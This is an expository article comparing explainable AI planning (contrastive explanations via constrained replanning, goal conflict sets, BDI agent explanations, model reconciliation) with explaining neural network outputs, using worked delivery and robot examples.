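# Explaining plans and search results compared with explaining neural network outputs

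## Plans, search results and network outputs as things to explain

Explainable planning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a planning program can answer people's questions about its plans. Such a program, called a planner, takes a description of a situation, a goal and the available actions, and returns a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Neural network interpretability studies trained networks, which turn an input into an output using numbers, often billions of them, that were learned rather than written by hand. Researchers in that field look for the computation inside the network that led to a given output. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) set out an agenda for explaining plans just after DARPA, the American defence research agency, had launched an explanation programme concerned mainly with machine learning. Many current agents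 (programs that act over a series of steps) contain both a network and a search or a planner, so someone who asks such an agent "why did you do that?" may be asking about either part.

### The planning task and the network's number

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a monograph on planning for and with people, defines a planning task as a tuple M = ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩. F is a set of facts, each true or false. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment, and any fact missing from the set is false. A is the set of actions, I the initial state, G the facts that must hold at the end, and C a function that gives every action a positive cost. Each action a has preconditions pre(a), which must hold before the agent can execute it, add effects adds(a), which it makes true, and delete effects dels(a), which it makes false. The agent can execute a in state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, and the next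 state is then

s′ = (s ∖ dels(a)) ∪ adds(a).

Suppose a van has to take one parcel from a depot to a clinic. The van and the parcel both start at the depot, the goal is "parcel at clinic", and there are four actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes | Cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | van at depot, parcel at depot | parcel in van | parcel at depot | 2 |
| Drive by ring road | van at depot | van at clinic | van at depot | 11 |
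| Drive by bridge | van at depot | van at clinic | van at depot | 14 |
| Unload | van at clinic, parcel in van | parcel at clinic | parcel in van | 2 |

A plan is valid if the agent can execute every action in order and the last state contains the goal. Its cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and it is optimal if no valid plan has a lower cost. Loading the parcel, taking the ring road and unloading is a valid plan with a cost of 15. It is also optimal, because only unloading puts the parcel at the clinic, unloading requires a loaded van at the clinic, and the fastest drive there takes 11 minutes.

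Both properties are relative to M. If workmen have dug up the ring road and M doesn't include this, the plan is still optimal in M but the parcel arrives late. M contains nothing about how to search. Fox and colleagues quote the planning researcher Drew McDermott's maxim that such models should hold "axioms, not advice", and conclude that a person can understand the model without knowing how the planner works.

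A neural network's output is the value of a function, y = f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ the learned weights. Suppose the 11 minutes in the table came from a network trained on past trips, with the date, hour and weather as input. The 11 has no preconditions or goal. Running the network again would give 11 again, but this would confirm only the arithmetic, and there is no equivalent of checking a plan step by step.

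### Five questions about one delivery

People run together at least five questions about a case like this, and each has its own correct answer.

The plan is valid because each action's requirements are met when it is carried out. Loading needs the van and the parcel to be at the depot, where both are, and driving needs the van to be there too. Unloading needs a loaded van at the clinic, which the drive has provided. We can check this using only M and the plan, without considering other plans.

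*Why is it better than another plan?* Going over the bridge would take 18 minutes instead of 15, and the whole difference is in the drive. This answer needs an alternative plan and a measure for comparing the two. Fox and colleagues note that the person asking may be using a different measure from the planner's (tolls instead of minutes, say), in which case the right reply is to point out the difference.

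One question about a plan is how the search found it. Suppose the planner always extends the unfinished plan with the shortest total time so far. It first extends the plan that only loads the van (2 minutes), then one that sends the van out empty by the ring road (11 minutes), which is a dead end. Next it extends the plans with a loaded van on the ring road (13) and an empty van on the bridge (14), another dead end, and it stops at the complete plan of 15 minutes. Whoever maintains the planner may want to know this, but the clinic does not. A search that worked backwards from the goal could return the same plan through quite different steps. Fox and colleagues hold that a request for an explanation does not generally call for retelling the algorithm's steps in ordinary language.

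*Why did the network give this number?* Perhaps it gave 11 because today falls in the school holidays, when past trips were quick, and the same weights would have given 17 for a term-time date. The task model M cannot explain the 11, because it contains the number only as a constant. But if the estimate were 17 minutes, the bridge would be the better route, so the comparison of 15 with 18 is only as reliable as the network's estimate.

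*Why did the agent do this over the whole run?* Suppose that after loading, a traffic service reports that the ring road is closed. The agent calls the planner again, gets a plan over the bridge and follows it. Someone who asks why the van took the bridge needs to hear about the closure and the second call to the planner, neither of which is an action in either plan. Answering only that the new plan was valid and optimal, since it was the only one left, would be true but would omit both.

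*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) sorts explanations by what they refer to. Algorithm-based explanations describe the procedure that produced the decision, and they mostly serve people who debug it. Model-based explanations refer to the task description instead. Most work in the field is model-based, because one can check the properties of a solution without knowing how it was found. A model-based explanation may help users who cannot work out the model's consequences unaided, or who believe something different about the task. For users with different beliefs, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposed changing the user's model until the plan is optimal in it. The survey also includes a smaller group of explanations that summarise or describe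 the plan itself.

In this division, validity and comparison are model-based, while the search history and the network's number are algorithm-based. Under the algorithm-based heading, the survey lists both a tool that draws search trees and maps of which parts of the screen influenced a game-playing network. That heading is too broad for an agent that has both a search and a network, because a list of abandoned partial plans has almost nothing in common with an account of learned weights. The survey excludes what happens during execution, so the whole run fits neither category.

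### Foils

"Why the ring road?" is an incomplete question. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that many why-questions are contrastive: they ask why this happened rather than that, and the "that" is the foil. In Lipton's *Making a Difference* the example is a famine in India. The drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while the failure to build up food reserves may explain why it struck India rather than other countries. The stock illustration is the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly answered the question why he robbed banks with "that's where the money is". As Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, retells the philosopher Garfinkel's analysis, Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, and his questioner had wanted to know why he robbed rather than not. (Sutton later denied having made the remark, as O'Toole (2013),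 in *I rob banks because that's where the money is*, notes. The example works either way.)

Under Lipton's Difference Condition, an answer must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil's absence. Loading the parcel helped cause the delivery by ring road, but the bridge plan also includes loading, so loading does not explain the choice between them. The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a looser test, which accepts a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil had the foil occurred. Lipton's objection to that test also applies to the van. The ring road being open passes Lewis's test, because it would not have helped the van cross the bridge, but it does not explain the choice if the bridge was open too.

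A foil may also be something that actually happened. One can ask why this van took the ring road while another took the bridge, or why the same van took the ring road on Monday and the bridge on Tuesday. Miller treats these questions separately from "rather than" questions because they compare two real situations instead of a real one with an imagined one.

In practice, people leave the foil out of their questions. Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example "Why did Elizabeth open the door?", which could mean rather than leave it shut, rather than open the window, or rather than let Michael do it. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave the door shut, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. Besch and Gerstenberg, in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, tested how people infer the missing foil. About 200 participants read 15 short scenarios;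 one group chose what a questioner had meant, and others judged which alternative they expected beforehand, which was closest to what happened, and which could have happened instead. The last judgement predicted the chosen foil best, accounting for 67 per cent of the variation. When language models did the same tasks, it accounted for 37 per cent in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which has since been superseded, and 3 per cent in the small model Qwen2.5-7B. These figures measure how consistent a model's judgements are with each other, so they do not directly show how often it guesses a person's foil wrongly. They are still a reason for caution about any system in which a language model must guess the foil before a planner can compute the comparison.

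Explanations also differ in scope. "The ring road saves three minutes today" is local because it concerns one decision. A global explanation concerns the model as a whole, but *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of "global" in work on classifiers. A rule such as "on any dry holiday morning the estimate is under 12 minutes" is global in the sense that it explains every case that meets its conditions. A description of the network's estimates for all dates and weather conditions is global in a much more demanding sense.

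### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users do better at their task because they trust the sensible-looking highlights, even though none of the highlights reflect how the system reached its answer. Usefulness is therefore no evidence of faithfulness, and Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly treats utility as a third quality to measure separately. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, because any explanation simplifies and will be wrong about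 some inputs. The risk of plausible but unfaithful explanations is acute when language models explain themselves. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train these models favours explanations that sound right.

It is less obvious how the distinction applies to plans. The comparison "15 minutes against 18" is true of the two plans even if the dispatcher chose by tossing a coin. Miller's survey would call it a justification, which states why a decision is good but need not describe how anyone reached it. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* also requires soundness, meaning that the stated reason must be the real one, so the decision changes if the reason turns out to be false. This can be tested by setting the bridge to 8 minutes and running the agent again. An optimal planner switches to the bridge, but an agent that has simply learned to take the ring road does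 not. For that agent, the time comparison was correct about the plan but was not the reason the agent chose it.

### Three kinds of hybrid agent

A hybrid agent here is one whose actions come from learned networks together with search, a planner or tools. (In planning research the word often means something else: Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, uses it for systems that mix discrete steps with continuous change.)

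One kind of system uses a neural network inside a tree search. The best-known example is the Go program AlphaGo. The network estimates how well a position will turn out and supplies a prior, which is the probability it gives each move before any search. Monte Carlo tree search then simulates many continuations, focusing on the promising ones. The program has explicit rules for Go but learns to judge which positions are good.

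In some systems, a language model calls a planner. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a framework in which language-model agents mediate between a user and planning software. If no plan can meet all the goals the user insists on, the software computes which goals conflict and which the user could give up, and the language model translates the questions and answers. The planner's guarantees cover only the task it received, so if the language model mistranslates a request, the planner can return a correct plan for the wrong task.

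The remaining kind of system uses a language model instead of a planner. The model writes a plan in text, calls tools such as a map service or a booking system, reads the results and continues. Its stated plan looks like a planner's output, but usually no one has written down the preconditions and costs needed to check it.

### Where the approaches disagree

Researchers look for explanations of such agents in three main places. The first is the task model. Hoffmann and Magazzeni (2019), in *Explainable AI Planning (XAIP)*, consider model-based techniques fundamentally better suited to explanation because their knowledge and reasoning are explicit. That is plainly right for the comparison of 15 with 18 minutes, but the task model doesn't help explain where the 11 came from. The second is the inside of the network, where researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to detect what the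 network represents, or replace internal activations to see whether the output changes. The third is the trace, which is the record of reasoning text, tool calls, results and state changes from a run.

The approaches differ on several points. When learned estimates decide which branches a search explores, it is debatable whether the finished tree explains the move or only shows the network's estimates in more detail. A network with no search around it might still plan internally, and that planning might or might not affect its behavior. A language model's stated plan may cause its actions or only accompany them. If nobody has written a task model, it is unclear what a contrastive explanation could compare. Even an explanation that is right on all these points may not help the person at the clinic notice that the agent has made a mistake.

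## Explaining a plan by comparing it with the alternative the user had in mind

When someone asks why a plan doesn't include some action B, software can answer by making a plan that does include B and showing the two together. Fox and colleagues proposed carrying out the original plan up to the point where the user would have done something else, inserting the user's action, and planning again from there. They also noted that the planner might simply undo the user's action and return to its original plan, which would make the answer worthless. Forbidding it to revisit the earlier state only partly solves this, because it can still rejoin the original plan a few steps later, and then the comparison shows little more than how much the detour adds to the plan.

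In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) treat the user's alternative as a constraint on the whole plan. They write Π for the planning task and φ for a condition that a plan either meets or fails, such as "the van crosses the bridge". To answer "why not φ?", the planner solves a new task, Π × φ, which they call the hypothetical model. Every plan for this task, called a hypothetical plan, is a plan for Π that also meets φ.

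David Smith, one of the co-authors, had argued in 2012 that people arrive at a good plan over several rounds of questions, often because their preferences differ from the planner's. The method therefore lets the user add a second condition to the first, go back and try a different one, or stop at any plan along the way.

All of this runs as a wrapper around the user's own planner because, according to *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019), people in safety-critical work would not accept an explanation from a planner or a model other than the ones they already trust. The wrapper works with any planner that reads PDDL2.1, a standard language for describing tasks with durations and quantities.

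### The five stages

Take the van again. The planner has returned a 15-minute plan: load the parcel, take the ring road, unload.

1. The user asks, "Why doesn't the van take the bridge?"
2. The software turns the question into a constraint: the action "drive by bridge" must occur in the plan.
3. It writes the constraint into the task, which gives the hypothetical model.
4. The planner solves the hypothetical model, which gives the hypothetical plan.
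5. The software shows both plans and highlights the differences.

Stage 3 takes some ingenuity, because a planning task consists of facts, actions and goals and has no place for a rule about which actions a plan contains. Krarup and colleagues compile the constraint, meaning that they rewrite it in terms the task does have. For the van, they would add a new fact, "bridge used", which is false at the start. "Drive by bridge" gets one more add effect, and the goal gets one more condition:

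adds′(drive by bridge) = {van at clinic, bridge used}

G′ = {parcel at clinic, bridge used}

The ring road plan is no longer valid, because "bridge used" is still false when it ends. Only driving over the bridge makes that fact true, so every valid plan now includes the bridge. The fastest of these takes 18 minutes. An ordinary planner can find it, because the extra condition works like any other goal. The software then checks the plan against the original task before showing it beside the 15-minute one.

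In the paper's example, two robots, Tom and Jerry, must deliver two pallets in a warehouse with six shelves. A robot has to set up a shelf before either robot can unload there, and they can't both be at the same shelf at once. In the original plan, Tom sets up the two destination shelves while Jerry carries both pallets, which takes 20.003 minutes. (The thousandths come from tiny gaps that the planner leaves between actions.) A user might ask why Tom doesn't load the second pallet, which is at a shelf he visits anyway. The hypothetical plan in which Tom loads that pallet takes 23.502 minutes.

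Forcing an action into a plan doesn't guarantee that the action is useful. When the question was why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, the planner returned a 23.004-minute plan in which Tom sets up shelf 4, nobody uses it, and everything else stays the same. Krarup and colleagues then tried a stricter constraint. The requested action marks the facts it makes true, later actions that depend on a marked fact pass the mark on, and at least one goal must carry the mark at the end. The new plan took 29.003 minutes. In it, Tom sets up shelf 4, puts a pallet there and picks it up again, but the plan would still be valid if all three actions were removed. The user learns that the planner found no good use for shelf 4, but not whether one exists.

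### What people ask about plans

Krarup and colleagues recruited 15 people with no background in planning to find out which questions a system like this has to handle. The participants watched animations of three plans, in which a family crosses a river, trucks and planes deliver packages, and a robot arranges objects on a grid. They wrote down 168 questions, of which 157 were why-questions. The researchers classed 151 of the why-questions, or 89.9 per cent of all the questions, as contrastive questions about decisions in the plan. They sorted these into seven types and devised a way to compile each type.

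| Question | Times asked | How the constraint enters the task |
|---|---|---|
| Why is A not in the plan? | 17 | A adds a new fact, "A done", which becomes a goal |
| Why is A in the plan? | 75 | "A not done" is true at the start and required at the end, and A deletes it |
| Why A in this state, rather than B? | 35 | Keep the plan up to that state, apply B, and plan again from the result |
| Why is A before B, rather than after (or the reverse)? | 10 | The action that should come first adds a new fact, which the other requires |
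| Why is A outside this time window? | 6 | A requires a new fact that is true only during the window |
| Why is A not inside this time window? | 2 | A copy of A must occur during the window, and the ordinary A stays available |
| Why is A at this time, rather than earlier or later? | 6 | A must occur, and only on the other side of a new time limit |

The remaining 17 were "what" and "how" questions, or were about something other than the plan, such as why a square in the animation changed colour.

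The figure of 89.9 per cent is less impressive than it looks. For two of the three videos, participants were told to ask only about decisions or actions in the plan, though this probably mattered little, because 65 of the 67 questions about the unrestricted video were also why-questions. A larger problem is that when a participant didn't name an alternative, the researchers assumed the question meant "why A, rather than not A?" Only the 35 questions in the third row had to name a specific replacement. As with Elizabeth and the door, the person may have had a different alternative in mind. The study therefore shows that people ask "why" about plans and that a planner can use most of these questions, but not that the compiled constraint is the one the person meant.

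The participants had also heard the rules of each problem in detail. Krarup and colleagues cite a study of people assessing a program that played StarCraft, a strategy game in which much of what is happening is hidden. In that study, more than 70 per cent of the questions began with "what".

### How often the planner finds a second plan

A planner must answer questions quickly to be useful in a conversation. Krarup and colleagues took 12 benchmark problems about space station crews, crate depots and lifts, and generated ten random questions of each type for each problem, which made 840 constrained problems. The planner had three minutes for each, or six for those based on one difficult depot problem, and it failed to solve 86. Among the problems it solved, the median added planning time was under 4 seconds for each of the 12 original problems, and some constraints made planning much faster.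 A user who asked one of the other 86 questions would wait for the full time limit and get no plan.

The difficult depot problem, which took 245 seconds to solve even without a constraint, accounted for 29 of the 86 failures. Questions that removed an action from the plan failed in 30 of 120 cases (25 per cent), compared with 56 of 720 for all the other types. This difference matters more in practice because people asked that type of question most. Some of the removed actions may have been indispensable (one of the original plans had only 12 actions), in which case no alternative existed.

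In a separate test of follow-up questions, the researchers added up to twelve random constraints to each of 30 problems, excluding the type that replaces one action with another. The planner still solved 20 of the problems with all twelve constraints in place. When it failed, the cause was usually one difficult constraint rather than the growing number of constraints.

### When the user's alternative is better

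Some foils led to better plans than the original. In one case, replacing an action at random cut 84.83 from a plan whose duration had been 256.171. It may seem odd that a restriction can help. If c* stands for the cost of the cheapest plan for a task, then

c*(Π × φ) ≥ c*(Π),

because every plan for Π × φ is also a plan for Π. A constraint can therefore never improve on the best possible plan. If the hypothetical plan is cheaper, the original wasn't optimal. The planner had missed something, and the constraint happened to close off the part of the search where it was wasting its time.

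This is awkward for the whole approach. The user asked why the plan didn't include B, and the expected reply, that B would have been worse, is false. The planner left B out because its search had not reached the better plan when time ran out, and the method does not explain the search. In an earlier version of the paper, Krarup and colleagues accept that their explanations cannot directly address questions about the planning process. For such cases, they advise acknowledging that the user's plan appears to be better and showing where the saving comes from.

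A milder form of the problem arises when the hypothetical plan is worse. If it takes ten minutes longer, perhaps B really adds ten minutes, or perhaps the planner planned poorly around B. The difference between the two plans is guaranteed to equal the time B adds only if the planner is optimal, because an ordinary planner may not find the best plan with or without B.

### When the planner finds nothing

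If the planner returns no plan at all, the alternative is sometimes, but not always, impossible. Suppose the user asks why Tom sets up shelf 6 rather than loading the pallet there. After the switch, both robots are holding pallets. A robot holding a pallet can't set up a shelf, and no shelf is ready, so neither robot can ever put its pallet down. This proves that the alternative is impossible.

In the 86 failures, by contrast, the planner ran out of time. Better planners would reduce the number of such cases but could not eliminate them, because planning with numerical quantities is undecidable, which means no algorithm can settle every case. The software of Krarup and colleagues reports only that it obtained no plan and leaves the user to interpret this. The report is accurate, but a user would be wrong to read it as "your idea doesn't work".

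Sarwar addresses the same problem in hybrid systems, where quantities such as a car's speed change continuously between commands. Sarwar's framework also rewrites the task and plans again, and it covers some questions missing from the table above, such as whether a plan's duration is optimal. The software tests this by planning repeatedly under different time limits. If the planner finds no plan, the framework uses bounded reachability analysis to check whether any behaviour of the system within a set bound could reach the goal. If none could, the user can be told that no plan exists up to that bound, within a small numerical tolerance.

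Fox and colleagues had recommended a related technique, in which one gives a verification program the claim that the goal is never reached. Any counterexample is a plan, while a proof of the claim shows that no plan exists. They added that such a proof doesn't explain why there is no plan, and that turning an exhaustive search into a short argument is extremely hard. Sarwar's later work takes a first step by splitting an impossible task at waypoints that any solution would have to pass, so that the explanation can point to the part that fails.

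### Goals that cannot all be met

People often ask about goals rather than particular actions, and software can answer these questions in ways that hold for every possible plan. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* uses two definitions, both based on the set of goals the user would like to achieve. A minimal unsolvable subset, or conflict, is a group of these goals that no plan can achieve together, although every smaller group within it can be achieved. A minimal correction set is a group of goals whose removal makes all the others achievable together, when removing only part of the group would not.

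In the paper's example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Cooking and the match both happen in the evening, so the only conflict is the pair {cooking, match}. (The paper's formula misprints this as two separate sets, {cooking} and {match}, which would mean that the parent couldn't do either one even alone.) Giving up either one resolves the conflict, so the minimal correction sets are {cooking} and {match}, and neither includes shopping.

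The correction sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts, where a hitting set contains at least one goal from every conflict. The parent must drop at least one goal from every conflict, because the goals in an untouched conflict still can't be achieved together. Doing so is also enough, because any impossible set of goals contains a conflict, and the remaining goals don't. Suppose that visiting a grandparent also clashes with cooking. The conflicts are then {cooking, match} and {cooking, visit}, and the correction sets are {cooking} and {match, visit}. The parent can give up cooking dinner, or keep it and give up both the match and the visit.

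The software uses these sets to answer questions. Suppose the current plan includes shopping and the match, and the parent asks why it doesn't include dinner. The software looks for conflicts between dinner and goals the plan already achieves, and reports those goals, in this case the match. If the parent asks how to make time for dinner, it looks for a correction set that doesn't include dinner, and suggests canceling the match. If the parent asks "Can I cook dinner?", it answers no, because the framework assumes that someone who asks this doesn't want to give anything up.

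From one hypothetical plan with dinner and without the match, the parent could not tell whether some other plan has room for both. The conflict rules that out, but only because the software has established that no such plan exists, which is the difficult step discussed above. There can also be far too many conflicts to show anyone. One test task with 19 goals had 224 conflicts and 313 correction sets. In this framework a language model chooses and summarises them, and the researchers did not measure whether its summaries were correct.

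### From differences to reasons

Even a correct comparison may not tell the user why the plans differ. The conflict {cooking, match}, for example, leaves out the evenings. Fox and colleagues had this problem in an example with two planetary rovers. In the original plan, which had a duration of 53.003, Rover 0 collects a rock sample. They asked why Rover 1 doesn't collect it. When they ruled out Rover 0 for the task, the new plan had a duration of 63.006. They admitted that "because it would take longer" was not a very satisfactory answer, since Rover 1 now did everything and it wasn't clear why. When they required Rover 0 to do something, the planner sent it on a pointless drive. When they required it to achieve a goal without taking the rock sample, the planner found no plan.

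The explanation was in the task description. Rover 0 can't reach the soil sample, and only Rover 1 carries the camera needed for the photograph, so the rock sample is the only job Rover 0 can do. The researchers worked out this reason themselves, with some hints from the extra plans.

The warehouse example has the same weakness. The planner also gives the 23.502-minute plan, in which Tom carries the second pallet, when the user asks why Tom drives on from shelf 1 to shelf 2. For both questions, the screen shows the same two plans with the same differences highlighted, even though the reasons differ. Tom doesn't load the pallet because Jerry would have to wait eleven minutes at the next shelf before Tom was out of the way. Tom drives on to shelf 2 because staying at shelf 1 would block Jerry's delivery there.

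Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their interface leaves this reasoning to the user, and some participants in a second study asked for the logic behind the decisions. They suggest adding the causal links between actions, so that the software could report that without A it needed another way to achieve P, and B looked best. The task already contains the preconditions and effects needed for these links. This is therefore a serious objection to the present software, but not to explaining plans through the task model.

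*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives reasons without replanning, for a different kind of agent. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that stores beliefs (information about its situation) and desires (goals). It pursues its goals by choosing among recipes that a programmer wrote in advance. The recipes form a tree in which some nodes require the agent to complete every branch and others require it to choose one.

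Winikoff's example is an agent that has to get coffee. It can use the kitchen, which needs a staff card, or the office of a colleague called Ann, if Ann is there, or a shop, which costs money. The agent fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. If someone asks, "Why did you get your own card?", an earlier method of Winikoff and colleagues returns six factors:

- the agent had the goal of getting kitchen coffee;
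- a staff card was available;
- Ann was not in the office;
- the agent ranks kitchen coffee above shop coffee;
- it had its own card;
- it ranks using its own card above borrowing one.

If the user asks, "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", the explanation includes only the last two reasons. The others explain why the agent chose the kitchen, and it would have gone there with either card.

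In general, the foil determines which factors the explanation includes. The method finds the point in the tree where the action and the foil diverge, and keeps only the factors from that choice downwards. It also drops the preconditions of earlier actions, because it assumes that someone who asks about this step accepts the previous ones. If the user doesn't name a foil, the method considers every action with which the agent could have started a different branch, and keeps any factor relevant to at least one of them. This makes the answer longer but avoids having to guess which foil the user had in mind.

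Because these factors come from the tree that the agent used to make its choice, they are closer to the agent's real reasons than a comparison with a plan made afterwards. The rankings are the weak part, because in the basic version of the method they only show that the agent values the option it took more than the other open option. "I got my own card because I prefer to use my own card" adds nothing to the fact that the agent got its own card. Winikoff notes that programmers can attach explicit values to the options, which allows more precise reasons. The foil also has to be in the tree already, so the method cannot explain why the agent didn't get coffee in a way that the programmer left out. A planner, by contrast, can try out a combination of actions that nobody had thought of.

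Replanning has its own limitation because it does not show what the user believes about the task. Krarup and colleagues warn that people may accept an explanation because they have misunderstood it, and come away with a wrong idea of the task without anyone noticing.

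## Explaining a plan by correcting the user's model of the task

Suppose the dispatcher at the clinic believes the bridge takes 9 minutes, while the planner's task model has 14. The dispatcher expects the bridge plan to take 13 minutes, so the planner's choice of the 15-minute ring road plan looks like a mistake. The software could show that the bridge plan takes 18 minutes in total, but the dispatcher would still have to work out where the extra five came from. It would be simpler to tell the dispatcher that the bridge takes 14 minutes.

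Much earlier work explained plans in terms of the planner's own model, which Chakraborti and colleagues call a "soliloquy". They argue that a plan puzzles people when it isn't optimal in their own model of the task, so their method, model reconciliation, corrects that model. Krarup and colleagues instead leave the user's beliefs alone and add the user's constraint to the planner's task.

### The model reconciliation problem

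Let M_P be the planner's model and M_U the user's. Write c(π, M) for the cost of a plan π in a model M, which is infinite if the plan isn't valid there; c* is the lowest cost, as before. A model reconciliation problem consists of a plan and the two models, where the plan is optimal for the planner:

c(π, M_P) = c*(M_P).

The models may differ in the initial state, the goal, or the preconditions, effects and costs of actions. To compare them, the researchers break each model into single statements, such as "the van starts at the depot" or "unloading requires the parcel to be in the van". A correction changes M_U by adding a statement found only in M_P or removing one found only in M_U. The corrected model, M′, therefore lies between M_U and M_P.

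Chakraborti and colleagues set four requirements for an explanation:

- Completeness: the plan is optimal in the corrected model, so c(π, M′) = c*(M′), and no foil looks better to the user.
- Conciseness: there are few corrections to take in.
- Monotonicity: the plan stays optimal whichever of the remaining differences the user learns about later.
- Computability: the software can find the explanation without too much work.

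Meeting all of these requirements at once is hard. A list of every difference between the models is easy to compute, complete and monotonic, but it may be very long. A list of only the differences that concern the plan's actions may be shorter but omit a difference that matters. For example, the ring road plan doesn't use the bridge, so this list would leave out the bridge's travel time, which is the only thing the dispatcher has wrong.

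The researchers therefore define two kinds of explanation in between. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in the user's model. A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest set that makes the plan optimal and keeps it optimal after any further corrections.

### The Fetch robot

One example is Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm. It has to tuck the arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. To carry a block to another place, it plans four actions: pick up the block, tuck the arm, move, and put down the block. The user has a simpler idea of how the robot works.

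| Action | Planner's model | User's model |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso | Requires neither |
| Tuck | Tucks the arm and lowers the torso | Only tucks the arm |
| Crouch | Lowers the torso | Lowers the torso |

In the user's model, the robot could pick up the block, move, and put it down, so tucking the arm looks like a waste of time. The models differ in three ways, so there are eight possible sets of corrections. The results for each set are below, assuming every action costs 1.

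| What the user has learned | Cheapest plan in the user's model | The robot's plan in that model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | One action too long |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | 4 | Optimal |
| Moving requires a lowered torso | 4 | Not valid |
| Tucking lowers the torso | 3 | One action too long |
| Moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso | 5 | Not valid |
| Moving requires a tucked arm; tucking lowers the torso | 4 | Optimal |
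| Moving requires a lowered torso; tucking lowers the torso | 4 | Optimal |
| All three | 4 | Optimal |

The minimally complete explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. With that one correction the user can no longer find a shorter plan.

Now suppose the user reads in the manual that moving also requires a lowered torso. This is true, but it ruins the explanation. The user still doesn't know that tucking lowers the torso, so they will think the robot needs a separate crouch and that its four-action plan would fail.

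Chakraborti and colleagues' minimally monotonic explanation avoids this. The user learns that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers it. If the user later learns about the tucked arm as well, the plan will still be optimal.

The pair "moving requires a tucked arm" and "tucking lowers the torso" is just as good by their definition. It also has two corrections, and it still holds when the remaining correction is added. But the two pairs leave the user with different beliefs. After the researchers' version, the user still thinks that the robot can move with its arm stretched out, as long as it crouches. The robot's plan is optimal in that model, but so is a plan that replaces tucking with crouching, which the real robot must not follow. Both can be optimal because optimality only means that no other plan is better. The other pair would be much more useful to someone who was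 going to steer the robot by hand. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, mention an earlier finding that people do sometimes interpret theoretically equivalent explanations differently.

### Searching through models

An ordinary planner searches through states or partial plans. To find an explanation, the software searches through models, and each step of the search involves a whole planning problem. For a minimally complete explanation it starts from the user's model:

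1. Take the model with the fewest corrections so far, which at the start is the user's own.
2. Check whether the plan is optimal in it.
3. If it is, stop. The corrections made so far are the explanation.
4. If it isn't, create a new model for each correction that could come next, add these to the queue and return to step 1.

The search tries smaller sets of corrections before larger ones, so the first set that passes the test is as small as possible. Among sets of equal size, it prioritizes corrections that concern the robot's plan or the plan that currently looks best to the user, since other corrections can't change how those two compare. For Fetch, the user's model fails the test until the correction about the tucked arm is added.

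To find a minimally monotonic explanation, the search starts from the planner's model, where the plan is optimal, and puts the user's errors back. It looks for the largest set of errors that can remain while keeping the plan optimal, whichever of them the user later corrects. The explanation consists of all the other corrections. With Fetch, the plan fails if the user doesn't know that tucking lowers the torso, so the software can discard every set that contains this error. Either of the other two errors can stay, but not both, so the explanation contains two corrections.

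Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches on standard planning problems. In BlocksWorld, a block-stacking task, the two models differed in ten places. Minimally complete explanations needed 2 or 3 corrections, and minimally monotonic ones needed 3 to 5. In a planetary rover domain, also with ten differences, either kind needed only 1 or 2. In Logistics, the models differed in only five places, and the explanations included 4 or 5 of them.

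These figures depend on how the researchers made the users' models. They randomly deleted preconditions and effects from the planner's model, and a random deletion often has nothing to do with the plan. Real people's mistakes might cluster around the actions that puzzle them, in which case the explanations would cover a larger share of those mistakes. The simulated users also never believed in a precondition or effect that didn't exist.

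The main obstacle is the time it takes to find an explanation. On one BlocksWorld problem, the search for a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds with 3 differences between the models, 109 seconds with 5, 600 seconds with 7 and 6,850 seconds (nearly two hours) with 10. On an easier problem, the time rose only from 2 seconds to 48. Minimally monotonic explanations usually took even longer to find, although discarding hopeless sets of differences reduced the number of models to examine from 1,024 to between 32 and 128.

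A cleverer algorithm is unlikely to fully remove this difficulty. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* (2022) points out that an explanation always exists, because the software can list every difference. But deciding whether one exists with exactly k corrections is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists generally believe to be harder than NP, the class that contains many familiar scheduling and packing puzzles. Roughly, the problem is to decide whether some choice of k corrections makes the plan work and every shorter plan fail. There may be a huge number of choices, and a huge number of plans to rule out for each one.

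Chakraborti and colleagues also tried a shortcut that replaces the check for optimality with three others: that the plan is valid, that its cost has fallen or the plan the user expected has failed, and that each action in the plan being explained contributes something. This usually gave an explanation of the same length. In two of the Logistics problems, though, it stopped after 3 corrections where 5 were necessary, so the user could still have found a better plan.

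### When the user's model is uncertain

All this assumes that the software has the user's model, that this model uses the same vocabulary as the planner's, and that the user reasons well enough to find the best plan in it. On the first assumption, Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that "there is, of course, no PDDL inside the human's head". The software only has an estimate of the user's model, and their 2021 paper allows parts of it to be uncertain.

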